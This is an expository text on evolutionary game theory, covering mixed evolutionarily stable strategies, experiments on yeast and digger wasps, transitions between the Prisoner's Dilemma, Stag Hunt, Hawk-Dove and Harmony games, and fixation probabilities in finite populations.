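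An animal can play a mixed strategy without deciding anything. In Fisher's sex-ratio example, we could describe a parent as choosing between sons and daughters, but Maynard Smith (1982) notes in *Mixed strategies* that the random sorting of sex chromosomes produces the even ratio in birds, mammals and fruit flies.

An ESS is one strategy that a whole population could adopt, so the ESS test applies directly to the uniform population. (For a stable mixture of pure types, biologists often use the term *evolutionarily stable state*, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains.) Let strategy I play hawk with probability 0.4, and let a mutant J play hawk with some other probability *q*. Against I, hawk and dove both earn 1.2, so J earns 1.2 whatever *q* is, exactly as much as I earns. Since this is a tie, the second ESS condition applies. Against J, strategy I earns more than J does by

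(0.4 − q)(4 − 10q)/2 = 5(0.4 − q)².

The squared term is positive unless *q* is 0.4, so strategy *I* is an ESS. If the mutant always plays hawk, *I* loses 1.2 against it, while the mutant loses 3 against another hawk. If the mutant always plays dove, *I* earns 2.8 against it, while the mutant earns only 2 against another dove.

The same calculation for a player who hunts stag with probability 0.6 gives −5(0.6 − q)². Every mutant again does as well against this mixture as the mixture does against itself, but here the mutant does better against its own kind than the mixture does against the mutant, so the mixture is not an ESS.

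Selection in favour of the mixture is weak because only contests with mutants break the tie. If 1% of the animals always play hawk, they earn 0.018 less than the rest. If pure hawks and pure doves appear together in a ratio of two to three, the overall rate of hawk play stays at 40% and selection doesn't act on them. Selection therefore controls how often the population plays hawk, but not how the animals divide that behaviour among themselves.

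The result also depends on how strategies are inherited and which others are available. Maynard Smith and Parker warn that under sexual reproduction, the genes may be unable to maintain the proportions the ESS requires. Their simulations suggest that the population then gets as close as it can. They also report that Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, in the larger set of strategies that included Retaliator. Bullies escalate but retreat if the opponent escalates in return.

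All mixed ESSs have this tie in payoffs. According to the **Bishop-Cannings theorem**, published in 1978, every pure strategy used in a mixed ESS earns the same against the mixture as the mixture itself does. If one of them earned more, a mutant that played only that strategy could invade. None can earn less either, because the mixture's payoff is their weighted average, so another would have to earn more.

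Bishop and Cannings also proved that the set of pure strategies used by one ESS cannot contain the set used by another. Suppose F is a mixed ESS and G uses only strategies that F uses. Then G does as well against F as F does against itself. Since F is an ESS, it must do better against G than G does against itself, so F can invade G. The 40% mixture is therefore the only ESS of the Hawk-Dove game, and the Stag Hunt, which has two pure ESSs, cannot have a mixed one.

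The theorem predicts that two behaviours in a stable mixture will be equally successful. But the two strategies in the Stag Hunt are also equally successful at its threshold, which is unstable. To show that a mixture is stable, a biologist in the field therefore needs evidence that each behaviour does better than the other when it is rare.

### Yeast that share sugar

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden looked for this advantage in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). Yeast can live on sucrose but prefers the simpler sugars glucose and fructose. It obtains them by making invertase, an enzyme that breaks down sucrose near the cell wall. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that the cell captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar, while the rest diffuses away to other cells. Making the enzyme burdens the cell, so a producer resembles the driver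 who shovels the snow.

The researchers mixed producers with a strain that could not make invertase. The non-producers spread when they were rare, and the producers did too over a wide range of conditions. The mixed cultures therefore moved toward coexistence whichever strain started out rare. The researchers could change the outcome by altering the burden of making the enzyme or the amount of glucose in the culture.

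Coexistence depends on the 1% that producers capture and on growth not rising in proportion to sugar. A little extra sugar speeds growth much more in a starved culture than in one already rich in glucose, so the captured share makes up for the burden of making the enzyme only when producers are scarce. If growth did rise in proportion to sugar, the 1% would be worth the same to a producer at any mixture, and one strain would always win. In line with this, *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that cooperative yeast spread when they keep more of a shared resource for themselves.

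The experiment is good evidence that rarity is an advantage, but weaker evidence for a game played in pairs, because many cells draw on the same sugar at once. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* notes that the results also fit public goods games in which a whole group shares a benefit that does not rise in proportion to the contributions. It adds that population size may change during the competition, whereas much of the theory assumes it stays roughly constant. A producer also makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so it is not a fixed type like a dove.

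MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, estimated the stable mixture of invertase producers and non-producers. To measure how much making invertase reduces fitness, they first cultured the strains without sucrose, where the enzyme was useless, and found that non-producers had a 4% fitness advantage. On sucrose, a population of producers alone grew at 0.56 doublings an hour, against 0.46 for non-producers alone. When the two strains competed on sucrose plates, the producers' relative fitness fell as their starting share rose. By fitting a curve to these results, the researchers estimated an equilibrium of about 38% producers when the strains were better mixed and 46% when they were poorly mixed. Poor mixing helps producers because more of the sugar reaches other producers.

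In the same experiments, the final number of cells was highest when both strains were present, which contradicts the idea that a population does best without defectors. MacLean and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of waste that the simple snowdrift game leaves out. Yeast use glucose inefficiently when it is abundant, and producers adjust their output of invertase to the glucose around them, not to the amount of sucrose left to digest.

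Even in a two-player game, universal cooperation gives the highest average payoff only if a cooperator and a defector together earn no more than two cooperators (b + c ≤ 2a). The Hawk-Dove game is on this boundary, since a hawk and a dove together earn V, as do two doves. Any bonus to a mixed pair would make a population with some hawks the most productive. But selection would not necessarily produce the best mixture, and in MacLean and colleagues' model of the yeast, the equilibrium differed from the most productive proportion.

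### Digger wasps

In the wild, researchers usually have to study whatever proportions of strategies already exist. *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins, 1979) used detailed field records from two North American populations of *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female usually works alone to dig a burrow and stock it with food for her young, but occasionally two females occupy the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there.

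The researchers tested two explanations of the sharing. In one model, some wasps start burrows and others join them, and the founders do better when joined. If so, sharing would benefit unrelated females. The data decisively contradicted this model. Dawkins later wrote in *The group delusion* (2010) that a stable habit of the kind it described could have prepared the way for insect societies.

In the other model, wasps choose between digging a burrow and entering an existing one. Diggers often have to abandon a burrow that has become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that enters it saves the work of digging. But an entering wasp cannot tell whether a burrow is abandoned or still in use, so sharing is an unfortunate by-product of trying to avoid digging. The more wasps enter, the fewer empty burrows there are for each of them, and the more often they share and fight.

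The model's numerical predictions fitted one population very well but failed in the other. The researchers called this one of the only examples of a mixed ESS in nature then known. They tested whether digging and entering were equally successful at the proportions found in the field. Unlike in the yeast experiments, they did not change those proportions to see whether the population would return to them.

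Maynard Smith pointed out that even when animals are known to switch tactics and the payoffs are equal, it may be difficult to tell which of several mechanisms is responsible. For example, either an inherited tendency to dig with a certain probability or learning from experience could produce the pattern. Brockmann and colleagues tried replacing the word "strategy" with "decision", meaning a moment when an animal commits its future time to a course of action.

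### When effort comes in degrees

In the continuous snowdrift game, two drivers stuck in a snowdrift each choose how much effort to put into shovelling, from 0 to 1. A driver who invests *u* while the other invests *v* receives B(u + v) − K(u), where the benefit B depends on their joint effort and the cost K depends only on the driver's own. Benefit and cost need not be proportional to effort, so investing 0.5 every time can give a different payoff from investing 1 half the time.

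Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in 2004 that small mutations can split a uniform population into high and low investors. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, showed that the reverse can also happen. Two sets of functions from their simulations, where *s* is the joint investment, illustrate the difference:

- Game 1: B(s) = 7s − 1.7s² and K(u) = 4.6u − u²
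- Game 2: B(s) = 6s − 1.4s² and K(u) = 4.8u − 1.6u²

If players can invest only 0 or 1, both games have a stable equilibrium in which half the population invests 1 and half invests 0. If investment can change in small steps, a uniform population in either game evolves towards investing 0.5. The games differ in what happens to a mutant once everyone else invests 0.5.

| | Mutant invests 0 | Everyone else, at 0.5 | Mutant invests 1 |
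|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 3.075 | 3.25 | 3.075 |
| **Game 2** | 2.65 | 2.60 | 2.65 |

In game 1, any departure from the middle level of investment lowers a player's payoff, so the uniform population is stable. In game 2, players gain by investing more or less than the others, so the population divides. Sasaki and Okada simulated both games with 10,000 players. In game 1, a population that began as half full investors and half non-investors converged on a single intermediate investment. In game 2, a population that began with no investment rose to the middle level and then split towards the two extremes.

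Benefits level off as joint investment grows, which favours moderate investment. But costs also level off, so a player who is already working can do more at little extra cost, which favours the extremes. The population splits only if costs level off faster than benefits, but not so much faster that the population no longer evolves toward the middle level. It never splits when each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as it might for a tiring shoveller. Sasaki and Okada found that merging occurs under a wider range of conditions than splitting.

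The split in game 2 leaves everyone worse off. Each player earns 2.60 when all invest 0.5. The first players to depart from that level earn slightly more, but once half invest everything and half invest nothing, they all earn 2.30. This outcome is known as the "tragedy of the commune". In game 1, merging raises the average payoff from 2.65 to 3.25, although Sasaki and Okada found other cases in which gradual evolution led to a lower average than the two-strategy equilibrium.

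The stable coexistence of two types can therefore depend on the absence of intermediate types. In the yeast experiments, one strain had a working invertase gene and the other did not, so the experiments could not show whether small changes in enzyme production would eventually have merged the two strains.

Selection can also maintain variety in how far animals will escalate a fight. In Maynard Smith and Parker's "graduated risk" game, each animal has a limit to how far it will escalate, and the one with the higher limit takes the prize unless either is injured first. No single limit is stable. If all the animals shared one, a mutant willing to go slightly further would win every contest that did not end in injury, at almost no extra risk. If they all fought until one was hurt, a mutant that backed down at once would do better.

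When C exceeds V, the ESS is a spread of limits over the whole range. With V = 4 and C = 10, their formula implies that 40% of contests end in injury, compared with 16% in the two-strategy game. The average payoff is zero because an animal that always backs down at once wins nothing without risking injury, and all strategies in a mixed equilibrium earn the same average payoff.

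## Two routes from the Prisoner's Dilemma to full cooperation

The Stag Hunt's threshold and the Hawk-Dove game's stable mixture both follow from fixed payoffs. But payoffs can change, for example when prey grow larger or a group starts to punish defectors, and a large enough change turns one game into another. A Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Harmony game, in which everyone ends up cooperating, by passing through either the Hawk-Dove game or the Stag Hunt. Cooperation increases smoothly on the Hawk-Dove route, but on the Stag Hunt route the population either keeps defecting or switches abruptly to full cooperation.

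### A map of the four games

As the snowdrift game showed, a constant added to every payoff makes no difference to selection. Dividing all the payoffs by a positive number changes only its speed. Any game in which two cooperators earn more than two defectors therefore has an equivalent version where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. That leaves two payoffs. T, for temptation, is what a defector earns against a cooperator, and S, for the "sucker's payoff", is what a cooperator earns against a defector. With (a, b, c, d) = (1, S, T, 0), the replicator equation becomes

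x' = x(1 − x)[(1 − T)x + S(1 − x)].

The differences a − c and b − d, whose signs distinguish the four games, are now 1 − T and S.

| | T above 1 | T below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 0** | Hawk-Dove | Harmony |
| **S below 0** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

On this map the running Stag Hunt lies at T = 0, S = −1.5 and the running Hawk-Dove game at T = 1.4, S = 0.6. In both games the interior rest point is

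x = S/(S + T − 1),

which again gives 0.6 for each.

A Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 becomes a harmony game with T = 0.5 and S = 0.5 if S rises by 1 and T falls by 1. The two routes differ only in which change comes first. Suppose the payoffs change slowly and a few cooperators and defectors are always present.

| S raised first: T, S | Cooperators | T lowered first: T, S | Threshold | Cooperators |
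|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1.5, −0.5 | none | 0 |
| 1.5, 0 | 0 | 1, −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5, 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75, −0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.25, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5, −0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0 | jumps to 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | none | 1 |

On the Hawk-Dove route, the interior rest point leaves x = 0 when S rises above 0 and reaches x = 1 when T has fallen to 1. The point is stable, so the population follows it to full cooperation. On the Stag Hunt route, the rest point starts at x = 1 when T falls below 1 and moves down. This point is unstable and acts as a threshold, so a population of defectors stays near x = 0 until the threshold falls to zero. The few cooperators present can then spread through the whole population.

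The effect of a half-finished change therefore depends on which payoff changes first. Raising only S by 1 makes half the population cooperate, whereas lowering only T by 1 changes nobody's behaviour. It does reduce the threshold to one half, so a large enough influx of cooperators could now tip the population to full cooperation.

### Going back

On the Hawk-Dove route, reversing the payoff changes brings cooperation back down through the same levels. It begins to fall when T rises past 1, is back to one half at T = 1.5, and disappears when S reaches 0.

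On the Stag Hunt route, full cooperation survives when S falls back below 0, because T is still below 1 and a lone defector among cooperators earns less than they do. It collapses only when T rises to 1. At T = 0.5, S = −0.5, the population is all defectors on the way out and all cooperators on the way back, a dependence on the past that physicists call hysteresis.

Helbing and Lozano (2009), in *On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, classify these routes and combine them. Their combined route goes through Hawk-Dove to harmony, then partway back, to the Stag Hunt. Everyone ends up cooperating under Stag Hunt payoffs, whereas a direct move to the same payoffs could have left everyone defecting. They suggest using taxes that vary over time to follow this route. A temporary change in S can thus have a permanent effect, provided that T stays below 1 afterwards.

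A population can switch suddenly between defection and cooperation without its state depending on history. If S rises and T falls so that S + T stays equal to 1, the payoffs pass through T = 1, S = 0, and the replicator equation reduces to x' = x(1 − x)(1 − T). Defectors win when T > 1 and cooperators win when T < 1, so the population switches at T = 1 whether T is rising or falling. Dependence on history, or hysteresis, requires a range of payoffs at which both outcomes are stable, and only the Stag Hunt has one.

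Measuring this difference would require changing the payoffs slowly. Just after S passes 0 on the Hawk-Dove route, cooperators have only a slight advantage. At S = 0.1, they double about every seven time units while rare. If payoffs changed faster than that, the population would lag behind in both directions and its history would seem to matter. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas* (2019) reports that, in lattice simulations, the snowdrift game settles quickly and the Stag Hunt much more slowly, because compact clusters of cooperators take time to form.

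The contrast between the routes also depends on random mixing. *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013) describes hysteresis-like behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma on networks when the payoffs change very slowly. On a network, different arrangements of cooperators and defectors can persist at the same payoffs, so a population's state can depend on its history even if it never plays a Stag Hunt.

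### Repetition turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

When the same two players meet again and again, a player can make cooperation conditional. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) from the table of four games, and let two players meet for *n* rounds on average. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give the payoffs for tit-for-tat and constant defection, which with these numbers are:

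| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3n | n − 1 |
| **Always defect** | n + 4 | n |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. A constant defector exploits tit-for-tat once, for 5, and then earns 1 in each remaining round. Tit-for-tat does better against its own kind when 3n is greater than n + 4, which means more than two rounds. The game is then a Stag Hunt, and its threshold is

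x* = 1/(2n − 3).

Tit-for-tat earns more than defection once its share of the population exceeds 1/5 in a 4-round game, or 1/17 in a 10-round game. Over 10 rounds, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 against another tit-for-tat player, while a defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player, so even rare meetings between tit-for-tat players make up for being exploited in the first round against each defector.

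Rescaled to the map, the repeated game lies at T = 2/n and S = −1/(2n). Repetition lowers T quickly and brings S closer to 0, but S never gets there, since a tit-for-tat player always loses 1 in its first round with a defector. However long the game lasts, constant defection remains stable against a single tit-for-tat player in a very large population. (In a small population, a single tit-for-tat player can have a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant.)

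In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) finds the same argument in Thomas Hobbes, who told a "Foole" who thought it reasonable to break agreements that nobody who knew of the breach would cooperate with him again. Skyrms models this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays (3, 1, 4, 2) and continues after each round with probability 0.6, for an average of 2.5 rounds. Players either always defect, or cooperate until their partner defects and defect from then on. The payoffs become (7.5, 4, 7, 5), a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3. If the chance of another round were below one half, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future meetings turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the Stag Hunt without solving it, because Hobbes's reply will not persuade a Foole who expects to meet other Fooles.

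These thresholds apply only while the population contains just two strategies. If players know which round is the last, a player who copies tit-for-tat until then and defects at the end earns 3n + 2 against tit-for-tat, which is more than tit-for-tat earns against itself. Giving each round a fixed chance of being followed by another removes this problem, because players can't tell which round is the last. Players who always cooperate create another problem, because among tit-for-tat players they earn the same as everyone else, so their number can drift upwards. In a game of 10 rounds, once they make up more than about 44% of such a population, a constant defector earns more than both the tit-for-tat players and those who always cooperate.

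### Payoffs that evolve

A mutation can change what an animal gains from an encounter as well as how it behaves. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets both evolve in simulated populations of 100 players. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by K and raises its partner's by B. Pairs repeat the game endlessly, and each move depends on what both players did in the previous round. The simulations began with B = 3 and K = 1, which rescale to T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, the starting point of the two routes.

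With these payoffs fixed, cooperative strategies soon dominated. Stewart and Plotkin then allowed mutations that raised or lowered the benefit and the cost together, with B = 1.25K + 1.75. Among cooperators, selection favours raising both, because mutual cooperation then pays more. At K = 5 and B = 8, for example, it pays 3 instead of 2. But T has also risen to 2.67 and S has fallen to −1.67, so the payoffs have moved away from harmony. As B/K falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion, and defectors take over. Average payoffs often ended up lower than at the start, even though mutual cooperation would have paid more.

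In a further set of simulations, mutations could also let a cooperator recover part of the benefit it loses to a defector. Since only exploited cooperators use this ability, it spread after cooperation had collapsed. It raised S above 0, turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a snowdrift game, as on the first leg of the Hawk-Dove route. T stayed above 1, however, and the populations never reached full cooperation. Instead, pairs came to take turns cooperating. Once an exploited cooperator recovers the whole benefit, two players who alternate average B − K/2 each, which is more than the B − K each would earn if both always cooperated.

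The collapse depends on the trade-off between benefit and cost. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation remained stable when mutations could raise the benefit at no extra cost. When costs rose faster than benefits, selection reduced both, and cooperation became more common even though its payoff was lower. But the collapse persisted under weak selection and when payoffs mutated more rarely than strategies.

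Their biological example is the Vibrionaceae, a family of marine bacteria that release iron-gathering molecules and share the iron. Some mutations change how much of the molecule a cell makes, while others improve the cell's uptake but use more energy. Defectors are often common among these bacteria, as the model predicts, but a snowdrift game with fixed payoffs would predict that too. According to *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014), the researchers suggested that microbes could provide a direct test.

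### Hunters that grow

*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) derives the whole Hawk-Dove route from a model of predators that hunt in pairs. Each predator either stalks the herd or openly chases it. Chasing costs twice as much, but it scatters the herd and helps the partner, so chasers are the cooperators. The payoffs depend on body size, *m*, which also evolves. In the paper's numerical example, a predator of size *m* can eat an amount *m* and kill prey of mass m³. Predators up to size 1 therefore eat everything they kill, while larger ones leave meat that a partner whose own hunt failed can eat.

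Their success rates and costs put the game at these points on the map:

| Predator size | T | S | Probability of chasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.26 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |

Leftovers raise S, because a chaser that fails can now eat from a stalker's kill. In this example, any leftovers at all make chasing better than stalking against a stalking partner. Leftovers also lower T, because the meat a failed hunter finds makes up for the slightly lower success rate of chasing beside another chaser. As size m increases from 1 to √2, the probability of chasing, 2 − 2/m², rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At size √2, one carcass feeds two predators. At this size and above, the two behaviours do equally well beside a chaser and chasing does better beside a stalker, which puts the game on the border of harmony.

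Predators evolve to be larger for a reason unrelated to cooperation, and this growth changes the game. Above a size of about 0.58, a slightly larger predator catches enough extra meat to outweigh the higher cost of hunting. Predators below that size evolve to be even smaller and keep stalking. This route also requires that prey mass grow faster than appetite and that successful hunters do not guard their leftovers.

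The smooth path also assumes that mutations in size are small and rare, and that behaviour reaches its new ESS before the next mutation spreads. Király and colleagues show that behaviour can then jump from one pure strategy to the other only if the payoffs pass through a Stag Hunt or through the point T = 1, S = 0. This result holds for any payoffs that vary continuously with size, but the particular route depends on numbers they chose for illustration and did not measure in real predators.

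### When cooperation changes its own payoffs

Payoffs may also respond directly to how many individuals cooperate. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, let the game slide between two others as the share of cooperators rises. Suppose that it is harmony (T = 0, S = 0.25) when nobody cooperates and a Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 2, S = −1) when everybody does. At any share *x* in between, T = 2x and S = 0.25 − 1.25x, and a cooperator's advantage over a defector works out as

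0.25(1 − 3x)(1 + x).

This is positive below x = 1/3 and negative above it, so one third is a stable mixture. But the game at that point has T = 2/3 and S = −1/6, which makes it a Stag Hunt, and if those payoffs were fixed, one third would be an unstable threshold. Quetti and colleagues call such cases "chimera games". A rise in cooperation would normally favour cooperators in a Stag Hunt, but here it also makes defection more rewarding, and this second effect is larger.

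These mixtures require payoffs to shift in favour of defection as cooperation spreads. If the game instead moves towards harmony, the linear model has no stable mixture, and the starting share can determine whether everyone ends up cooperating or defecting. When payoffs depend on a past level of cooperation, the population can overshoot, and in one example cooperation oscillates indefinitely once the delay exceeds about 4.2 time units. If payoffs respond only weakly until cooperation is common, a stable mixture can exist alongside a stable uniform population, so the outcome again depends on where the population starts.

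Other forms of feedback give different results. In Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, cooperators and defectors gradually swap payoffs as the environment deteriorates, and the swap is complete when everyone defects. This multiplies the usual payoff difference by 2x − 1, where x is the share of cooperators, so the difference changes sign when x is below one half. Every Prisoner's Dilemma therefore settles at exactly 50% cooperators, and the harmony game gains a threshold at 50%. The level of temptation affects neither figure, because both follow from assuming that the swap is complete and symmetrical.

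### Punishment that adapts

Punishing defectors lowers T, but it helps the first cooperators only if it also raises S. Helbing and Lozano model group pressure that lowers only T, most strongly when everyone defects and not at all when everyone cooperates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, lowering T by (8/3)(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators, creates a threshold at 25% cooperators and a stable mixture at 75%. Universal defection remains stable however strong the pressure is, since a lone cooperator still gets −0.5. When cooperators lose some of their own payoff by punishing defectors, S falls as well.

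In Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, punishment is a separate quantity that builds up while cooperators are scarce and fades when they are common. It lowers T and, if it is well aimed, compensates cooperators who meet defectors. Their main example begins as a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.6, and punishment starts to fade once more than half the population cooperates. What happens depends on how much of the penalty benefits cooperators:

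- At 20%, universal defection is stable even under maximum punishment. The game has become a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 1/6, and a population of defectors cannot cross it.
- At 40%, cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn, and the game cycles through the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and harmony.
- At 80%, the population settles at half cooperators with punishment at 4/9 of its maximum. Here T is about 1.11 and S about 0.11, which is a Hawk-Dove game.

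When punishment targets defectors, an equilibrium between punishment and cooperation is stable only if the game at that point is Hawk-Dove. No chimera game arises here because punishment takes time to build up and cannot correct a disturbance immediately. The value of one half is built into the model, since punishment stops growing at that level regardless of the payoffs.

Full cooperation is stable in this model only if T is below 1 when there is no punishment. When Ke and colleagues start from a Stag Hunt (T = 0.9, S = −0.6) and let 80% of the penalty benefit cooperators, strong punishment can temporarily lift S above 0. Cooperators spread, punishment fades and the payoffs return to those of the Stag Hunt, but everyone now cooperates. Helbing and Lozano sought this kind of lasting effect from a temporary change, using taxes. Groups of more than two can show a similar dependence on history.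 *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) reports hysteresis in a public goods game with punishment, where the level of cooperation depended on whether the return on contributions was slowly rising or falling.

### Reputation and limited reasoning

Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that people who reason less thoroughly can be better at reaching the good equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. They first change the payoffs, suggesting that humans care so much about their reputation that they would rather be cheated than cheat, so T falls below S and both are negative. The game is still a Stag Hunt by the signs in the replicator equation, but its threshold is now always below one half. For example, the threshold is 2/7 when S = −1 and T = −1.5.

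They then compare two kinds of player. One calculates the average payoff of each action and therefore defects whenever the expected share of cooperators is below the threshold. The other imagines trying each action once, against a partner who cooperates with probability *x*, and picks whichever turned out better. This second player cooperates if the imagined cooperation succeeds, which happens with probability *x*. It also cooperates if both trials go badly, because being cheated (S) now feels better than cheating (T). The total probability is

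x + (1 − x)x = 2x − x²,

which is always greater than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. Two such players who each start with a 10% expectation of cooperation will cooperate 19% of the time, then revise their expectations upwards until both always cooperate. The threshold has gone, although players who are certain of defection remain stuck.

Without the change in payoffs, the advantage disappears. In an ordinary Stag Hunt, a failed attempt at cooperation is worse than either result of defecting, so a player who tries each action once cooperates with probability exactly *x*, and expectations do not tend to rise. The advantage therefore depends largely on the reputational motive, which Bairagya and Chakraborty assume instead of deriving from selection. Trying each action twice can also make mutual defection stable again for some payoffs.

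Their main result is that calculating players cannot invade a population of players who try each action once. They derive this by letting expectations settle before selection acts and averaging payoffs equally over all possible starting expectations. A group that had always hunted hare would start with expectations close to zero. At those expectations, calculating players keep defecting with each other, while players who try each action once slowly learn to cooperate.

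## Chance and population size

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with 59% stag hunters always loses them, and a mixture of hawks and doves lasts forever. Both results assume that births and deaths occur at exactly their average rates, which is nearly true in a very large population. In a small population, a few extra births by chance can raise the share of stag hunters above the threshold, and a few chance deaths can eliminate the hawks.

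### One birth and one death at a time

The usual model of chance in a finite population is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, adapted it to games. A population of N individuals repeats these steps:

1. Everyone plays everyone else, and each individual's average payoff determines its fitness.
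2. One individual reproduces. Each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness.
3. The offspring copies its parent's strategy and replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so N stays the same.

In the version that Nowak and colleagues use, fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. The number *w*, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. At w = 0 the game makes no difference and the population changes by luck alone, which biologists call neutral drift. In the replicator equation *w* would only change the speed of evolution, but here it determines how far selection outweighs chance. (Fitness cannot be negative, so in the running Hawk-Dove game, where a hawk can lose 3, *w* can be at most 1/4.)

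Suppose, with w = 0.1, that four of ten hunters hunt stag. Three of a stag hunter's nine possible partners also hunt stag, so it earns 5 × 3/9 = 1.67 and has a fitness of 1.07. A hare hunter earns 3 and has a fitness of 1.2. The number of stag hunters rises if a stag hunter reproduces and a hare hunter dies, which has a 22% chance of happening. The number has a 25% chance of falling, and otherwise stays at four. Selection is against the stag hunters, but their number is almost as likely to rise as to fall.

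Without mutation, the process ends when one strategy has taken over. The probability that a single mutant's descendants do so is its fixation probability, ρ. To find it, let φ_i be the chance that the mutants take over when there are *i* of them, and let f_i and g_i be the fitness of a mutant and of a resident at that point. Steps up and down from *i* occur in the ratio f_i to g_i, and φ_i must equal its own average after the next step. It follows that

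φ_{i+1} − φ_i = (g_i/f_i)(φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

Each increment is the previous one multiplied by g_i/f_i. The increments add up to 1, because φ is 0 with no mutants and 1 with N of them, so

**ρ = 1/(1 + Σ (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_k/f_k)),**

where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to N − 1. If the mutation makes no difference to fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. That is the neutral benchmark. Everyone in the population will eventually descend from one present member, and under pure drift each of the N members is equally likely to be that ancestor. Selection "favours" a mutant's takeover if ρ is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ is below.

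### The one-third rule

Stag hunters who start below the threshold do badly at first, but do well if they become common enough to pass it. Nowak and colleagues asked whether the later gains can outweigh the early losses, and found a simple answer for weak selection (very small *w*).

Let D_i be the mutant strategy's payoff advantage when there are *i* mutants, which is negative for a rare stag hunter. Under weak selection, g_i/f_i is approximately 1 − wD_i, and the product of the first *k* ratios is approximately 1 − w(D_1 + … + D_k). When these products are added up for every *k*, D_1 appears N − 1 times, D_2 appears N − 2 times, and the last advantage appears once. Selection therefore favours the mutant's takeover if

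(N − 1)D_1 + (N − 2)D_2 + … + D_{N−1} > 0.

The advantage D_i changes by the same amount with each extra mutant, so this weighted sum has the same sign as the advantage at the weighted average of *i*. That average is (N + 1)/3, or one third of a large population. A mutant thus has a better than neutral chance if its strategy would earn more than the resident one when a third of the population used it. In a Stag Hunt this means that

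**x* < 1/3.**

Low numbers of mutants count for more because drift passes through them more often. Most mutant lineages die out while they are still small, and the few that take over have to pass through low numbers too. *Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) cites an equivalent explanation, that a mutant on average meets residents twice as often as it meets other mutants. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) points out that one third is also the chance that a particular pair of lines meets first when we trace the ancestry of three individuals back.

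For a population of any size, putting i = (N + 1)/3 into the payoffs gives the condition that Nowak and colleagues derived for cooperators to replace defectors:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

Swapping *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* gives the condition for defectors to replace cooperators. The table applies both conditions to the running examples and to a Stag Hunt in which each hunter's share of a stag is worth 10 instead of 5. The larger share lowers the threshold to 0.3.

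| Single mutant | Residents | Selection favours takeover when |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter (share worth 5) | Hare hunters | never |
| Hare hunter | Stag hunters (share worth 5) | N is below 11 |
| Stag hunter (share worth 10) | Hare hunters | N is above 11 |
| Hare hunter | Stag hunters (share worth 10) | N is 2 |
| Hawk | Doves | N has any value |
| Dove | Hawks | N is above 5 |

In the running Stag Hunt example, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other once the population exceeds 11. Hare hunters have an advantage in smaller groups because a stag hunter cannot be its own partner. If three members of a group of five hunt stag, stag hunters make up exactly 60% of the group, but each has only two stag hunters among its four possible partners and earns 2.5, less than the 3 from hare. With N = 2, a lone stag hunter meets only the hare hunter and earns nothing, however valuable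 a stag is. Taylor and colleagues connect such cases with spite, because an individual in a tiny population can gain by lowering a competitor's payoff as well as by raising its own.

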